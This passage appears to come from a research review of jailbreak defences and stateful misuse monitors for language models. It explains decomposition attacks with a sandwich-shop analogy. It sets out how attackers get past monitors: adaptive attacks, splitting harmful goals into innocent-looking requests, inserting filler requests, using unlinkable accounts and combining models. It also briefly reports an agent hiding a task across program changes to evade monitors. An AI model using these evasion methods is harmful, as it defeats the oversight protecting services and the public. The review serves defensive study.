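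A search program chose the positions and marks. It began with 50 random rules, tried each on 230 attack prompts, then combined and altered the best ones over 105 rounds. Reš and colleagues tested the winning rule on 33 open models with 22 kinds of attack, and collected almost 850,000 answers both with and without the defence. The model Gemma3 12B scored each answer from 0 to 10 for compliance with the harmful request. With the defence, the average score fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. The average quality of answers to harmless questions, scored on a similar scale, fell only from 8.62 to 8.35.

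Reš and colleagues define three kinds of attacker, and the experiment covers only the weakest, who is unaware of any defence. The second knows that there is a defence but not the rule it applies, and the third knows the rule and can optimise against it. The third would have a large advantage, because AlcaTRAz always applies the same rule and the attacker could work out exactly what the model will receive. Reš and colleagues claim no robustness against such an attacker. They note that adaptive attacks have mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against two earlier defences, one of which also alters characters in the prompt. In their own test, an attack based on random search still had a median score of 8.

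Chen and colleagues tested SAID against six standard attacks, but their main experiments did not include an attack tuned to SAID. An attacker who knew how SAID works could run the whole defence privately, because its extraction instruction is public, its prefix stays the same after selection, and anyone can download the four models it protected. The attacker could then look for a play whose one-sentence summary sounds harmless.

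Fang and Fang tested Adversarial Prompt Disentanglement (APD) on 1,000 new attacks, which measure how well it recognises unfamiliar wording, but they wrote them without searching for prompts that APD misses. APD's classifier works from the output of BERT, and three of the four classifiers in the table of failed defences are also based on BERT. APD's classifier has additional features and a different design, so it might be harder to beat, but only an adaptive attack could establish that.

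### The tests compared

| Defence | Models and release years | Attacks | Judge of the attacks | Harmless prompts | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePD | Vicuna and Llama 2 (2023); Qwen 2 and Llama 3 (2024) | Automated attacks, encodings, fixed templates | Refusal phrases, then GPT-4 | 200 one-sentence questions | Yes, but apparently not optimised over the random wording |
| SAID | Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco (2023) | Six standard attacks | A GPT model | 800 general prompts, plus everyday requests | None in the main experiments |
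| APD | Not named | Three datasets and 1,000 rewritten attacks | Not named | From the same datasets | New wording only |
| SENTINEL | Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral (2023); Llama 3 (2024) | Seven kinds | Two trained classifiers | 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 borderline | Full access to the model, but only part of the defence attacked |
| DoubtProbe | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 (2024) | Nine sets | GPT-4o | 805 ordinary and 775 suspicious-looking | Three general attackers, without internal access |
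| RLM-JB | GPT-4o (2024); DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 (2025), all as detectors | 400 AutoDAN-style prompts and a public catalogue | None, because the study counts detections | 200 written by a model | None |
| AlcaTRAz | 33 open models (2023–2025) | 22 kinds | Gemma3 12B | 1,120 short questions from Quora | None |

SENTINEL and DoubtProbe have the most informative tests of the seven, because both faced some kind of adaptive attacker as well as harmless prompts that look suspicious. Neither test meets all the requirements. SENTINEL's attacker had access to the model but did not target part of the defence. DoubtProbe's attackers faced the whole defence, but without inside knowledge or large budgets.

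The judges are another source of uncertainty. AlcaTRAz used the same judge to choose its rule and to score the final results, so the rule may score well partly because it was selected to suit that judge. The five people who helped validate the judge also often disagreed with one another.

Comparisons with other defences need similar caution. In the AlcaTRAz study, the quality score for harmless questions fell from 8.62 to 1.10 with Llama Guard, a guard model that produced far fewer false alarms in other studies. Reš and colleagues warn that their own implementation may have caused the drop.

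### Which results apply to the models of 2026

Most of the protected models date from 2023 and 2024, and many have only 7 to 13 billion parameters. Even without an added defence, some leading models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted all the familiar techniques that Timm and colleagues combined. A defence that cuts the success rate of old templates from 80% to 5% on Vicuna may add almost no protection to such a model. The attacks that matter for these newer models take skilled people hours to find, and none of the seven studies in the table tested them.

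The published ASRs and FPRs therefore aren't reliable forecasts for current systems. Newer models should be better at extracting requests, since RePD worked better on larger models and GPT-4 was generally a better detector than GPT-3.5. But attackers can use newer models too. The PAIR attack on DoubtProbe used Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model, to write its prompts, and a current model might write much better ones.

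RLM-JB's detectors are the newest models in the table, but the attacks used to test them imitate a method from 2023. The results give only the share of attacks that the detectors flagged, not how many of the prompts would have obtained a harmful answer from a recent model.

Conclusions that follow from a defence's structure hold for old and new models alike. The act-on-any rule produces more false alarms as the number of segments grows, whichever imperfect guard model it uses, and it cannot detect harm that appears only when separately judged segments are combined. The erase-and-check guarantee also applies to any new filter once someone has measured how often that filter flags plain harmful requests.

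The failures that Nasr and colleagues found are probably relevant to current models, not only to small or old ones. One of their attacks beat Model Armor while it was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the closest thing to a sound test of a recent system, in which paid testers searched for jailbreaks. The testers targeted Anthropic's joint classifier, which does not divide the prompt. A decomposition defence would need a comparable test on a current model before anyone could give a reliable attack success rate for it.

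## Following a harmful goal across several requests

One customer of the sandwich shop spreads innocent-looking questions about the house sauce over a week. To stop this customer, the shop must judge the questions together, perhaps along with the chatbot's earlier answers.

### What counts as a decomposition attack

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the attack formally. Let *h* be a harmful goal and *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ a series of requests, and let ⊨ mean "is enough to accomplish". The series is a decomposition attack if

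{*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ} ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i*

In the shop example, *h* is the goal of learning the recipe, and the requests are the questions about ingredients, quantities and mixing. All the answers together give the customer the recipe, but no single answer does.

The definition does not require each request to look innocent. "How much mustard is in your secret sauce?" satisfies it because the question asks for only part of the recipe, but the shop would probably still refuse to answer. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets stricter conditions for its experiments. The service must refuse the goal when asked directly, the attacker's own model must be unable to achieve it without the service, and a filter that judges requests separately should allow every part. Without the last condition, a monitor can seem to have connected the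 requests when it has only caught one that was plainly bad.

### Why judging each request alone fails

A stateless monitor judges each request without using earlier ones, so it has the same limitation as a guard model that judges each segment separately. It must block the question about celery with the same probability whether an allergic customer or the patient customer asks it. More training could improve its understanding of the question, but it still couldn't identify which customer will combine the answer with other answers.

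The shop could block some of these questions at random. If the monitor blocks question *i* with probability *b*ᵢ, independently of the others, an attacker who asks each question once gets every answer with probability

(1 − *b*₁)(1 − *b*₂) … (1 − *b*ₖ)

With three questions and the same *b* for each, the shop would need *b* ≈ 63% to reduce the attacker's success to 5%. It would also turn away 63% of the honest customers who ask any of those questions. An attacker who can ask again after a random refusal would succeed more than 5% of the time, while the honest customers would be no better off.

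### What a stateful monitor reads and remembers

A stateful monitor uses earlier requests as well as the current one. Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by which part of the conversation it reads, when it makes an assessment, and how it turns what it has read into a suspicion score. The monitor flags the conversation when a score reaches a chosen threshold.

The simplest choice is to read only the user's requests. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a detector that does this and judges them before the model answers, because an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as email) may do something irreversible in a single response. But the detector cannot use evidence that appears only in the answers.

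The chatbot's answers matter because the same questions can lead it to reveal very different amounts of information. If a user asks what makes the sauce sharp, the chatbot could say "something tangy" or give the exact proportions of vinegar and mustard. A monitor that reads only the questions can't distinguish between these conversations.

A monitor that reads answers can check each one before or after the user receives it. *THRD* (2026) presents a defence that judges each answer after sending it and uses the verdict at the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful answer is rarely a complete violation and is more useful as a warning about where the conversation is going. But if an answer completes the harmful instructions, the user already has them by the next turn.

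The monitor also needs some form of memory. It can reread the whole conversation each time, or keep notes or a running score. Rereading may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, while one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

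### DecomposedHarm and the sequential monitor

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues created DecomposedHarm (2025) to test monitors on this kind of attack. According to Pramod and colleagues, the dataset splits harmful tasks for AI agents into series of seemingly benign requests, which people then checked. The part for agents has 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. The harmful series contain 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the goal becomes achievable.

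The accompanying defence is a sequential monitor. Each time a request arrives, a language model reads all the requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a malicious purpose. In the shop, it would read the celery question alone on Monday, then reread it with the vinegar question on Wednesday. The original evaluation counted any flag at or before the labelled request as a success.

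Pramod and colleagues ran the monitor's prompts on Gemma 4, an open model from Google, and added the agent's tool outputs to the monitor's input. With the basic prompt, which allows a reply of at most 30 tokens, the monitor flagged 94.4% of the harmful conversations at an FPR of no more than 10%. A version that reasons first, in up to 600 tokens, did only slightly better on this measure, flagging 94.9%.

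Small models may also be good enough for monitoring. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that sequential monitors still perform well on cheap models, and Pramod and colleagues found much the same with two monitors that read the whole conversation. Even on a model with 2 billion parameters, both of these monitors had an AUC of at least 0.90 on DecomposedHarm's attacks, where 0.5 would be chance.

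The sequential monitor did far worse in *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Running on GPT-5.2, it missed 41% of harmful dialogues and blocked 35% of harmless ones. On the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it blocked only 10% of harmless dialogues but missed 83% of harmful ones.

The difference probably comes from the conversations. Shen and colleagues used an automated attacker that chose each question based on the previous answers, and they matched the attacks with harmless dialogues about the same technical subjects. In the shop, these would be long, detailed conversations with people who want to make a different sauce. DecomposedHarm's harmless series are ordinary tasks with several steps, which should be easier to tell from an attack.

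Some steps in DecomposedHarm's attacks also seem to look suspicious on their own. Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that read only the agent's current message, and it still reached an AUC of 0.90. If every step had looked innocent, the AUC should have been close to 0.5. Part of the reason may be that the model writing the agent's replies was given the attacker's goal and sometimes acted on it too early. When they regenerated 50 attacks without revealing the goal, the results of a monitor that reads the whole conversation barely changed, but they did not report the same check for the single-message monitor.

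### Unrelated requests in between

An attacker can put harmless requests between the parts of an attack. The patient customer might ask about parking after the vinegar question and about birthday cakes before the question about mixing. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues found that inserting such requests at random makes the attack harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues built a harder set of attacks by adding a harmless request to each gap with a probability of one half. This lengthened the average harmful conversation from about 30 messages to 42.

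The insertions make the connection between the sauce questions harder to notice, but they don't remove any of the evidence. A monitor could still pick out those questions and reread them together. "Extract-and-evaluate", one of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested, does roughly this. One model call copies out at least five passages that bear on how suspicious the agent is, and another judges them without seeing the rest of the conversation. This helps only if the first call selects the celery question, which is unremarkable unless it is connected with the others.

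Some monitors also perform worse simply because the record is longer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests on a different monitoring task, using records of agents' work that were 2 to 64 turns long. Two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short records were barely better than chance on long ones, and this drop could not be predicted from their scores on the short records. Testing a monitor on five-message conversations therefore shows little about how it will perform on a week of messages.

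### TurnGate: finding the answer that completes the harm

TurnGate, the defence that Shen and colleagues developed, reads each answer before the user does and tries to block the one that would make the conversation sufficient for harm. At turn *t*, it receives the earlier questions and answers, the new question, and the answer that the chatbot proposes to send. Call all of this *x*ₜ. The closure turn for a goal *g* is

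*t*\* = the first *t* at which *x*ₜ is sufficient to achieve *g*

If the conversation never becomes sufficient, *t*\* is infinite and TurnGate should block nothing.

Suppose the customer has learned the ingredients on Monday and the quantities on Wednesday. On Friday, the chatbot drafts an answer explaining the order of mixing. This is the closure turn, because the answer would complete the recipe. If the draft said only "our cook mixes it fresh every morning", the recipe would still be incomplete and TurnGate should let the answer through.

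To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues. An automated attacker pursued forbidden goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, and an evaluator marked the "closure turn", when the attacker had learned enough to achieve its goal. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the correct decision at each turn. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for blocking at the closure turn and penalise it for missing that turn, blocking too early or blocking a harmless dialogue.

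On dialogues from goals held out of training, the results were as follows:

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Blocked at closure | Blocked earlier | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and answers | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| Sequential monitor on GPT-5.2, reading questions only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with one label per dialogue | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
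| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Llama Guard received the whole dialogue and still missed almost every attack, so access to the history is not enough by itself. Labels on individual turns also helped a great deal. When trained with only one label per dialogue, the same small model blocked early and often, rejecting 39% of harmless users.

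Reinforcement learning cut the share of attacks that TurnGate missed by about 20 percentage points. Early blocks rose by 13 points and blocks at the right turn by 7, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from stopping attacks sooner than necessary. TurnGate still blocked 16.6% of harmless dialogues. These dialogues were deliberately difficult, but a chatbot for chemistry students might get many like them.

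Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to read the answers because the questions alone don't show how much the user has learned. The argument is sound, but the table is weak evidence for it. GPT-5.2, which read the answers, missed more attacks than the sequential monitor, which did not, although GPT-5.2 also blocked fewer harmless dialogues. TurnGate differs from both in its training as well as in what it reads. A fair test would include a second TurnGate trained on the questions alone, which the main comparison lacks.

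Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against the automated attacker, which could go back and try another line of questioning when TurnGate blocked an answer. The attack success rate was 26% with one round of five attempts and just under 68% with five rounds. Intention Analysis, adapted to read the dialogue so far, did worse, with a rate close to 77% after five rounds. TurnGate therefore slows a persistent attacker but usually does not stop one.

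The monitor also misses more attacks in subjects it wasn't trained on. On cybersecurity dialogues, a version trained only on chemistry missed 50% of attacks, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. On chemistry dialogues, the version trained on cybersecurity missed 41%, compared with 12% for the one trained on chemistry. Shen and colleagues call this loss moderate.

### The harm window

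TurnGate aims at one exact turn. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford instead accept a flag anywhere within a "harm window", which opens when an agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal.

Suppose the shop's chatbot can open files and send email. A customer leads it through nine messages:

| Message | What happens | First flag at this message |
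|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks which sandwiches contain the sauce | Too early |
| 2 | The chatbot lists them | Too early |
| 3 | The customer asks how much vinegar and mustard the kitchen uses each week | Too early |
| 4 | The chatbot says it will open the kitchen's private records | In time; the window opens |
| 5 | It opens the records | In time |
| 6 | The customer asks for a summary of how the sauce is made, sent by email | In time |
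| 7 | The chatbot says it will write up the recipe and send it | In time |
| 8 | It sends the email | In time; the window closes |
| 9 | It confirms that the email has gone | Too late |

The window starts at message 4 because opening private records breaks the shop's rules, even though the customer does not yet have the recipe. Message 7 is the first commitment to the overall goal, and message 8 carries it out.

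Real windows vary in length. The median for decomposition attacks was 10 messages. In one 72-message attack from the benchmark, the window covers 44 messages. The agent had prepared a deceptive email well before that window opened, but Pramod and colleagues do not count a draft as harmful until the agent commits to sending it.

The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. The decomposition attacks come from DecomposedHarm, and Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools. Just under half of the transcripts concern prompt injection. The rest are harmless conversations and copies of attacks in which the agent refuses partway through. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were language models with different prompts, and three were based on guard models.

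### A high AUC with badly timed flags

The table gives results for six of the prompted monitors on decomposition attacks, with Gemma 4 as the monitoring model. The last two columns use thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless conversations:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
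| The purpose of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, in context | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages extracted from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| The inputs so far, with DecomposedHarm's basic prompt | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The inputs so far, with reasoning first | 0.958 | 94.9% | 26.1% |

A monitor can have an AUC above 0.95 and still flag most attacks at the wrong moment, because AUC uses only the highest score that each conversation reaches. Suppose a monitor scores the attack on the shop as high as 9 out of 10 and an ordinary catering order no higher than 4. It has ranked the two correctly whether the 9 comes at message 1, 7 or 9. AUC doesn't measure when the score first crosses the threshold, which is when the monitor flags the conversation.

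Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had appeared in the conversation.

Some of the early flags count as mistakes only under the benchmark's definition. The monitor that judges the purpose of all the tasks often flagged the user's request just before the window opened. In the shop example, this would be a flag at message 3, which would stop the chatbot before it opened the private records, as most shops would want. After adjusting for such cases, Pramod and colleagues found that this monitor did about as well as the one that judges the agent's latest action. DecomposedHarm's basic prompt tended to flag even earlier, and the adjustment did not improve its results in the same way.

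Stopping conversations too soon harms honest users whose conversations begin the same way as an attacker's, though stopping a real attacker early does no harm by itself. A false positive rate measures this harm only if the harmless test conversations include such beginnings. Early flags therefore suggest that a monitor may be reacting to a subject instead of to what the agent is doing.

The copies that end in a refusal test this directly. When the agent refused at the point where the window would have opened, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations on most models. The monitor that judges the purpose of the tasks gave the refusals scores of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on all but the smallest model. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. A shop might want to know that someone had nearly talked its chatbot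 into revealing the recipe, but it should not treat the attempt as a leak.

The timing figures are also uncertain. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for the results. Choosing them on separate conversations lowered the share of flags in the window by about 12 percentage points on average. A language model chose the message where each window starts, and a model from another company chose the same message in only 27 of 40 cases. Counting flags that came up to four messages early raised the figures for five of the monitors by 14 to 27 points but did not change their ranking.

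Judging the agent's action also worked for a wider range of attacks. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. When it read the same text but judged the agent's latest action, its AUC was 0.985.

### Classifiers that read the answer with its request

Anthropic has used a related idea in a deployed product. Cunningham and colleagues built a joint classifier that judges the model's answer in the context of the conversation, while the model is still writing. Suppose the chatbot's last answer to the patient customer is "two parts of the sharp one to one of the yellow". This is meaningless alone, but after earlier messages about vinegar and mustard it reveals the proportions.

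The first version needed a lot of compute because a fairly large model had to process everything. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by checking conversations in two stages. In the final system, a linear probe screens all traffic. The probe is a simple calculation on numbers that the protected model has already produced, so it adds very little compute. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The first probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to another check rather than a refusal.

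Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's original classifiers. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The original classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

Paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, and none of them found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The number of vulnerabilities is too small for a firm comparison with earlier versions. At the original design's rate, testers would find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none roughly 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the paid programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find universal jailbreaks for an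 intermediate version without the probes.

These tests are only indirect evidence about decomposition attacks. The testers were trying to get detailed answers to forbidden questions, whereas an attacker using decomposition needs only answers that the model is willing to give. A classifier that reads the conversation can use earlier messages, but developers still have to train it to recognise when permitted answers add up to a forbidden one.

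Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real spying operation. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), its operators had split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent.

Attacks that stay within one conversation may be easier to catch when the agent's actions reveal their purpose. Brown and colleagues used a standard monitor to look for cybersecurity tasks among ordinary programming. At a false positive rate of 5% per session, it caught essentially all the decomposition attacks within a single conversation, but it did much worse when the attackers used several accounts.

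### False alarms and stored histories

At the 10% false positive rate that Pramod and colleagues allow, a service that handles 100,000 innocent conversations would interrupt 10,000 of them. At the 0.05% rate that Anthropic reports per query, it would interrupt about 50, if each conversation counted as one query. Monitors that score well on a benchmark can therefore be far too sensitive for a real service. Part of the difference between the two rates may be because the test conversations are harder to classify than everyday traffic.

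Long innocent conversations are especially likely to be flagged by mistake, because the monitor checks them many times and false alarms accumulate over messages as they do over segments. An innocent history can also come to resemble a harmful one. Over a year, a caterer with allergic clients might ask about every ingredient in the sauce, how long it keeps and how much to order for eighty people, and end up with a history very like the patient customer's.

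Sun and colleagues note that grouping requests wrongly causes both missed attacks and false alarms. If the monitor splits one attacker's questions between two histories, neither may contain enough to raise suspicion. If it merges the questions of several innocent people, such as a family sharing one account, they may look like an attack.

The response to a flag affects how much these mistakes matter. If the monitor withholds only the answer that would complete the recipe, the caterer can telephone the shop instead. Closing the caterer's account on the same evidence would do much more damage.

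Rereading also takes more computing power. A monitor that reads each of 30 messages once, at 100 tokens each, processes 3,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole conversation after every message, it processes 46,500, and doubling the length of the conversation roughly quadruples that number. Services can store and reuse part of the earlier computation, as Cunningham and colleagues do. A monitor that checks complete answers also adds a delay, because the service must withhold the text until the check is finished. If the service shows the answer while the monitor is still reading, it cannot undo what the user has already seen.

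To link a customer's requests across the week, the shop must keep Monday's messages until Friday. The celery question is about an allergy, so the shop would be storing health information about every customer who asks it, and almost all of them are honest. A shorter storage period protects their privacy better, but an attacker can then succeed by waiting longer between questions.

Keeping only a suspicion score would be more private but less useful. The celery question looks harmless on Monday, so it would add almost nothing to the score. By Friday, the shop could no longer reread it beside the question about mixing. A short summary of what the chatbot has revealed about the sauce might be a reasonable compromise. It would leave out the allergy but record that the customer now knows about the celery. The shop would still need to know that the same customer asked both questions, which it may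 not if they use accounts it cannot link.

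## When the service cannot tell which requests belong together

An attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. A monitor that follows a whole conversation can stop this only if the service knows which questions came from the same person. If the attacker asks about ingredients, quantities and mixing from three accounts that the service cannot connect, each account's history contains only one innocent-looking question.

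### How permissible answers add up

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that most safety tests measure the wrong thing because they check only whether a model ever gives a forbidden answer. A model could pass every test and still provide forbidden knowledge in pieces, spread across permissible answers. Privacy researchers had found the same problem in datasets with names removed, where a combination of ordinary details could still identify someone.

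Glukhov and colleagues propose measuring how much a set of answers increases someone's confidence in the forbidden conclusion. If a safeguard limits the leak from each answer to *ε*, *k* answers can leak up to *kε*, plus an extra amount if the answers depend on one another. To keep the total leak below a fixed limit, the service has to make each answer less informative as the number of questions grows. They prove that such limits also restrict what honest users can learn, especially when their questions are close to the forbidden one.

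A model can also leak a secret that it has correctly refused to reveal. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless outputs contain some information about secrets in the model's context. An adversary trained to extract these secrets recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker can also send the pieces to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that testing models one at a time underestimates the risk. A capable model with good safety training can do the difficult but innocent part of a task, while a weaker model with less safety training does the easy but harmful part. In a test that involved writing working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, but neither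 exceeded about 3% alone. The service running the capable model may therefore never receive the harmful part of the task.

### Linked accounts and pooled answers

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues analysed how well any monitor could stop decomposition attacks when the attacker uses accounts that the service cannot link. They distinguish two ways of grouping requests:

- A *linkable group* contains the requests that the service can connect, for example through an account or the timing of the messages.
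- An *access coalition* contains the requests whose answers one party can combine.

The patient customer's three accounts are three linkable groups but one access coalition. If two housemates share an account but never discuss sauce, they are one linkable group and two access coalitions.

The analysis generously assumes that the defender's monitor has every past and present request, exact information about which ones are linkable, and unlimited computing power. The monitor can even have perfect information about which piece of a forbidden task each request supplies. It lacks only information about who will combine the answers.

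### Two weeks that look identical to the shop

Suppose one account asks about ingredients on Monday, another about quantities on Wednesday, and a third about mixing on Friday. All three accounts could belong to the patient customer, or they could belong to three strangers: someone with an allergy, someone on a low-salt diet and a keen cook. The wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases.

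The monitor has the same information on Monday in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. (If it chooses randomly, we assume it draws the same random numbers.) Its history is therefore also the same on Wednesday, and then on Friday, so it makes the same decisions on those days too. If it allows all three questions, the recipe leaks in one world, while in the other each stranger has only one piece.

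Let *O* be everything the shop can observe, and let *Y* = 1 if someone obtains the whole recipe. If the monitor sometimes allows all three questions, then

P(*O* | one customer) = P(*O* | three strangers), but

P(*Y* = 1 | one customer) > P(*Y* = 1 | three strangers) = 0

The shop therefore cannot tell from its observations whether the recipe has leaked. Sun and colleagues call this non-identification. It also applies to anything the shop computes from the requests, including the chatbot's answers, its hidden states and a guard model's scores, because the same requests produce the same results in both worlds. A monitor that reads the answers can still withhold or change them, but it gets no new evidence about who will combine them.

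This argument shows that both worlds are possible, but not that they are equally likely. If three new accounts ask complementary questions within a minute, the shop has some reason for suspicion, and the analysis allows the monitor to use such patterns. A pattern is weaker evidence the more often honest customers produce it.

### What protection costs honest customers

Suppose that in one week 40 honest customers ask about the ingredients, 25 about the quantities and 15 about mixing. The attacker asks each question once, and the shop cannot tell the attacker's questions from the others. The shop can stop the attack by blocking any one of the three questions for everyone. Blocking the mixing question turns away the fewest honest requests, 15 of 80, or about 19%.

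The shop could instead decide at random whether to block the mixing question that week. If it blocks an average of *B* honest requests, and *D* honest customers ask the least common question, the lowest ASR it can achieve is

ASR = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

If the service may wrongly block at most 1% of the 80 honest requests, *B* is 0.8 and the ASR is still about 95%. When there are several forbidden tasks, *D* is the sum of the smallest numbers for each task.

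The shop can do much better if its honest customers are regulars. Suppose caterers ask about mixing from the same accounts month after month, while the attacker always uses a new account and has only one try. The shop can refuse the mixing question the first time any account asks it. Each caterer is refused once, so the share of honest requests blocked becomes very small over time. In the data Sun and colleagues used, this kind of rule stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the honest requests.

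If most honest customers each ask one question from a new account, a rule against newcomers blocks them as often as it blocks the attacker. In that case, with the same data, stopping every attack required blocking 17.5% of honest requests. Sun and colleagues also tried random groupings between these extremes. With the 1% cap, the median attack success rate was 80%, and most groupings gave between 36% and 91%.

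Retries also remove the advantage a service gets from having regular users, because an attacker learns something useful from a refusal, while the service still can't tell whether it refused an attacker or an honest new user.

### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

Sun and colleagues tested these conclusions on 91 programming tasks that commercial models refuse when given whole. The tasks divide into 365 pieces, and the researchers assembled 11,393 requests for the same pieces in benign contexts. Automated tests confirmed that the answers did the same job.

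The researchers allowed each defence to wrongly block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated traffic. They set each policy's threshold on separate tasks, then measured the results on 20 families of test tasks and 11 further families that had not been used to develop the defences.

One of the ten policies was to do nothing, and another had perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplied. Among the eight realistic defences were adapted versions of the sequential monitor, of a monitor by Brown and colleagues that groups conversations across accounts, and of the system from *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares requests from all users. These are the results when the attacker asked for each piece once:

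| Policy | ASR, test tasks | Matched requests blocked | ASR, unfamiliar families | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, TwinGate, the cross-account monitor, and a monitor that keeps a record of each request's function | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| Sequential monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
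| Language model given descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of each piece | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

All ten defences stayed within the cap for ordinary traffic, but none stopped the attacks without blocking too many matched requests. Allowing retries made the attacks harder to stop, even in favourable settings where some defences had worked well at first.

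In the last row of the table, the monitor understood every request perfectly but still blocked more than a fifth of the honest ones, because it merged the histories of unrelated people. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group, it blocked no honest requests but missed every attack that used new accounts. A reference policy that also knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking anyone else.

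The results for the realistic defences deserve less weight. Four of them used a language model with only 2 billion parameters and gave it at most 400 characters of the current request. Almost all the matched requests opened with a longer passage of background, so the input was cut off before the actual question. The adapted TwinGate read only 64 tokens of each request, though the requests typically ran to more than 1,000. Sun and colleagues report these problems themselves. Repairing TwinGate's input made it better at recognising the pieces, but it still wasn't a usable defence.

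The design also guarantees part of the result, because the researchers rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's so that wording could not reveal the attacker. This tests the theory fairly, but real attackers may write in ways that honest users don't.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The analysis assumes that the service has no independent evidence of who is asking or how they will use the answers, but companies sometimes have such evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. Anthropic traced the accounts to the laboratories.

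This case shows that a company can sometimes link accounts meant to look unrelated. But the accounts averaged almost 700 exchanges each, which gave investigators far more evidence than three questions about a sauce would. The laboratories also already had the answers by the time Anthropic announced its findings.

The other main assumption is that the harmful task divides into innocent parts. Sun and colleagues screened 491 tasks, and 262 met their conditions. In the rest, some piece or the assembled result did not work. From those 262, they kept the 91 tasks with at least ten matched benign requests for every piece. The tasks tested were therefore chosen because they divide well and have many innocent counterparts, and all of them concern software.

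Defences can block more attacks when fewer innocent requests match the attacker's. If only attackers ask how to mix the sauce, the shop can refuse that question without inconveniencing innocent customers. When Sun and colleagues reduced the matched requests on the unfamiliar families to one for each attack request, two realistic defences met both caps and held the ASR to 40% and 65% at the first attempt. With about 12 matched requests for each attack request, every defence that met the caps let at least 99% of attacks through.

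The service may fail to stop a harmful task even when one part of it is plainly harmful. Jones and colleagues found that an attacker may be able to give that part to a weaker model and send the service only the innocent parts.

### TwinGate and the traces that attacks leave

TwinGate (April 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a service can catch decomposition attacks without knowing who sent each request. Bowen Sun led both this study and the later August analysis. TwinGate converts each request into two lists of numbers. One represents the request's ordinary meaning, and the other comes from a model trained to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together, even when they share few words, and to keep harmless requests away from them.

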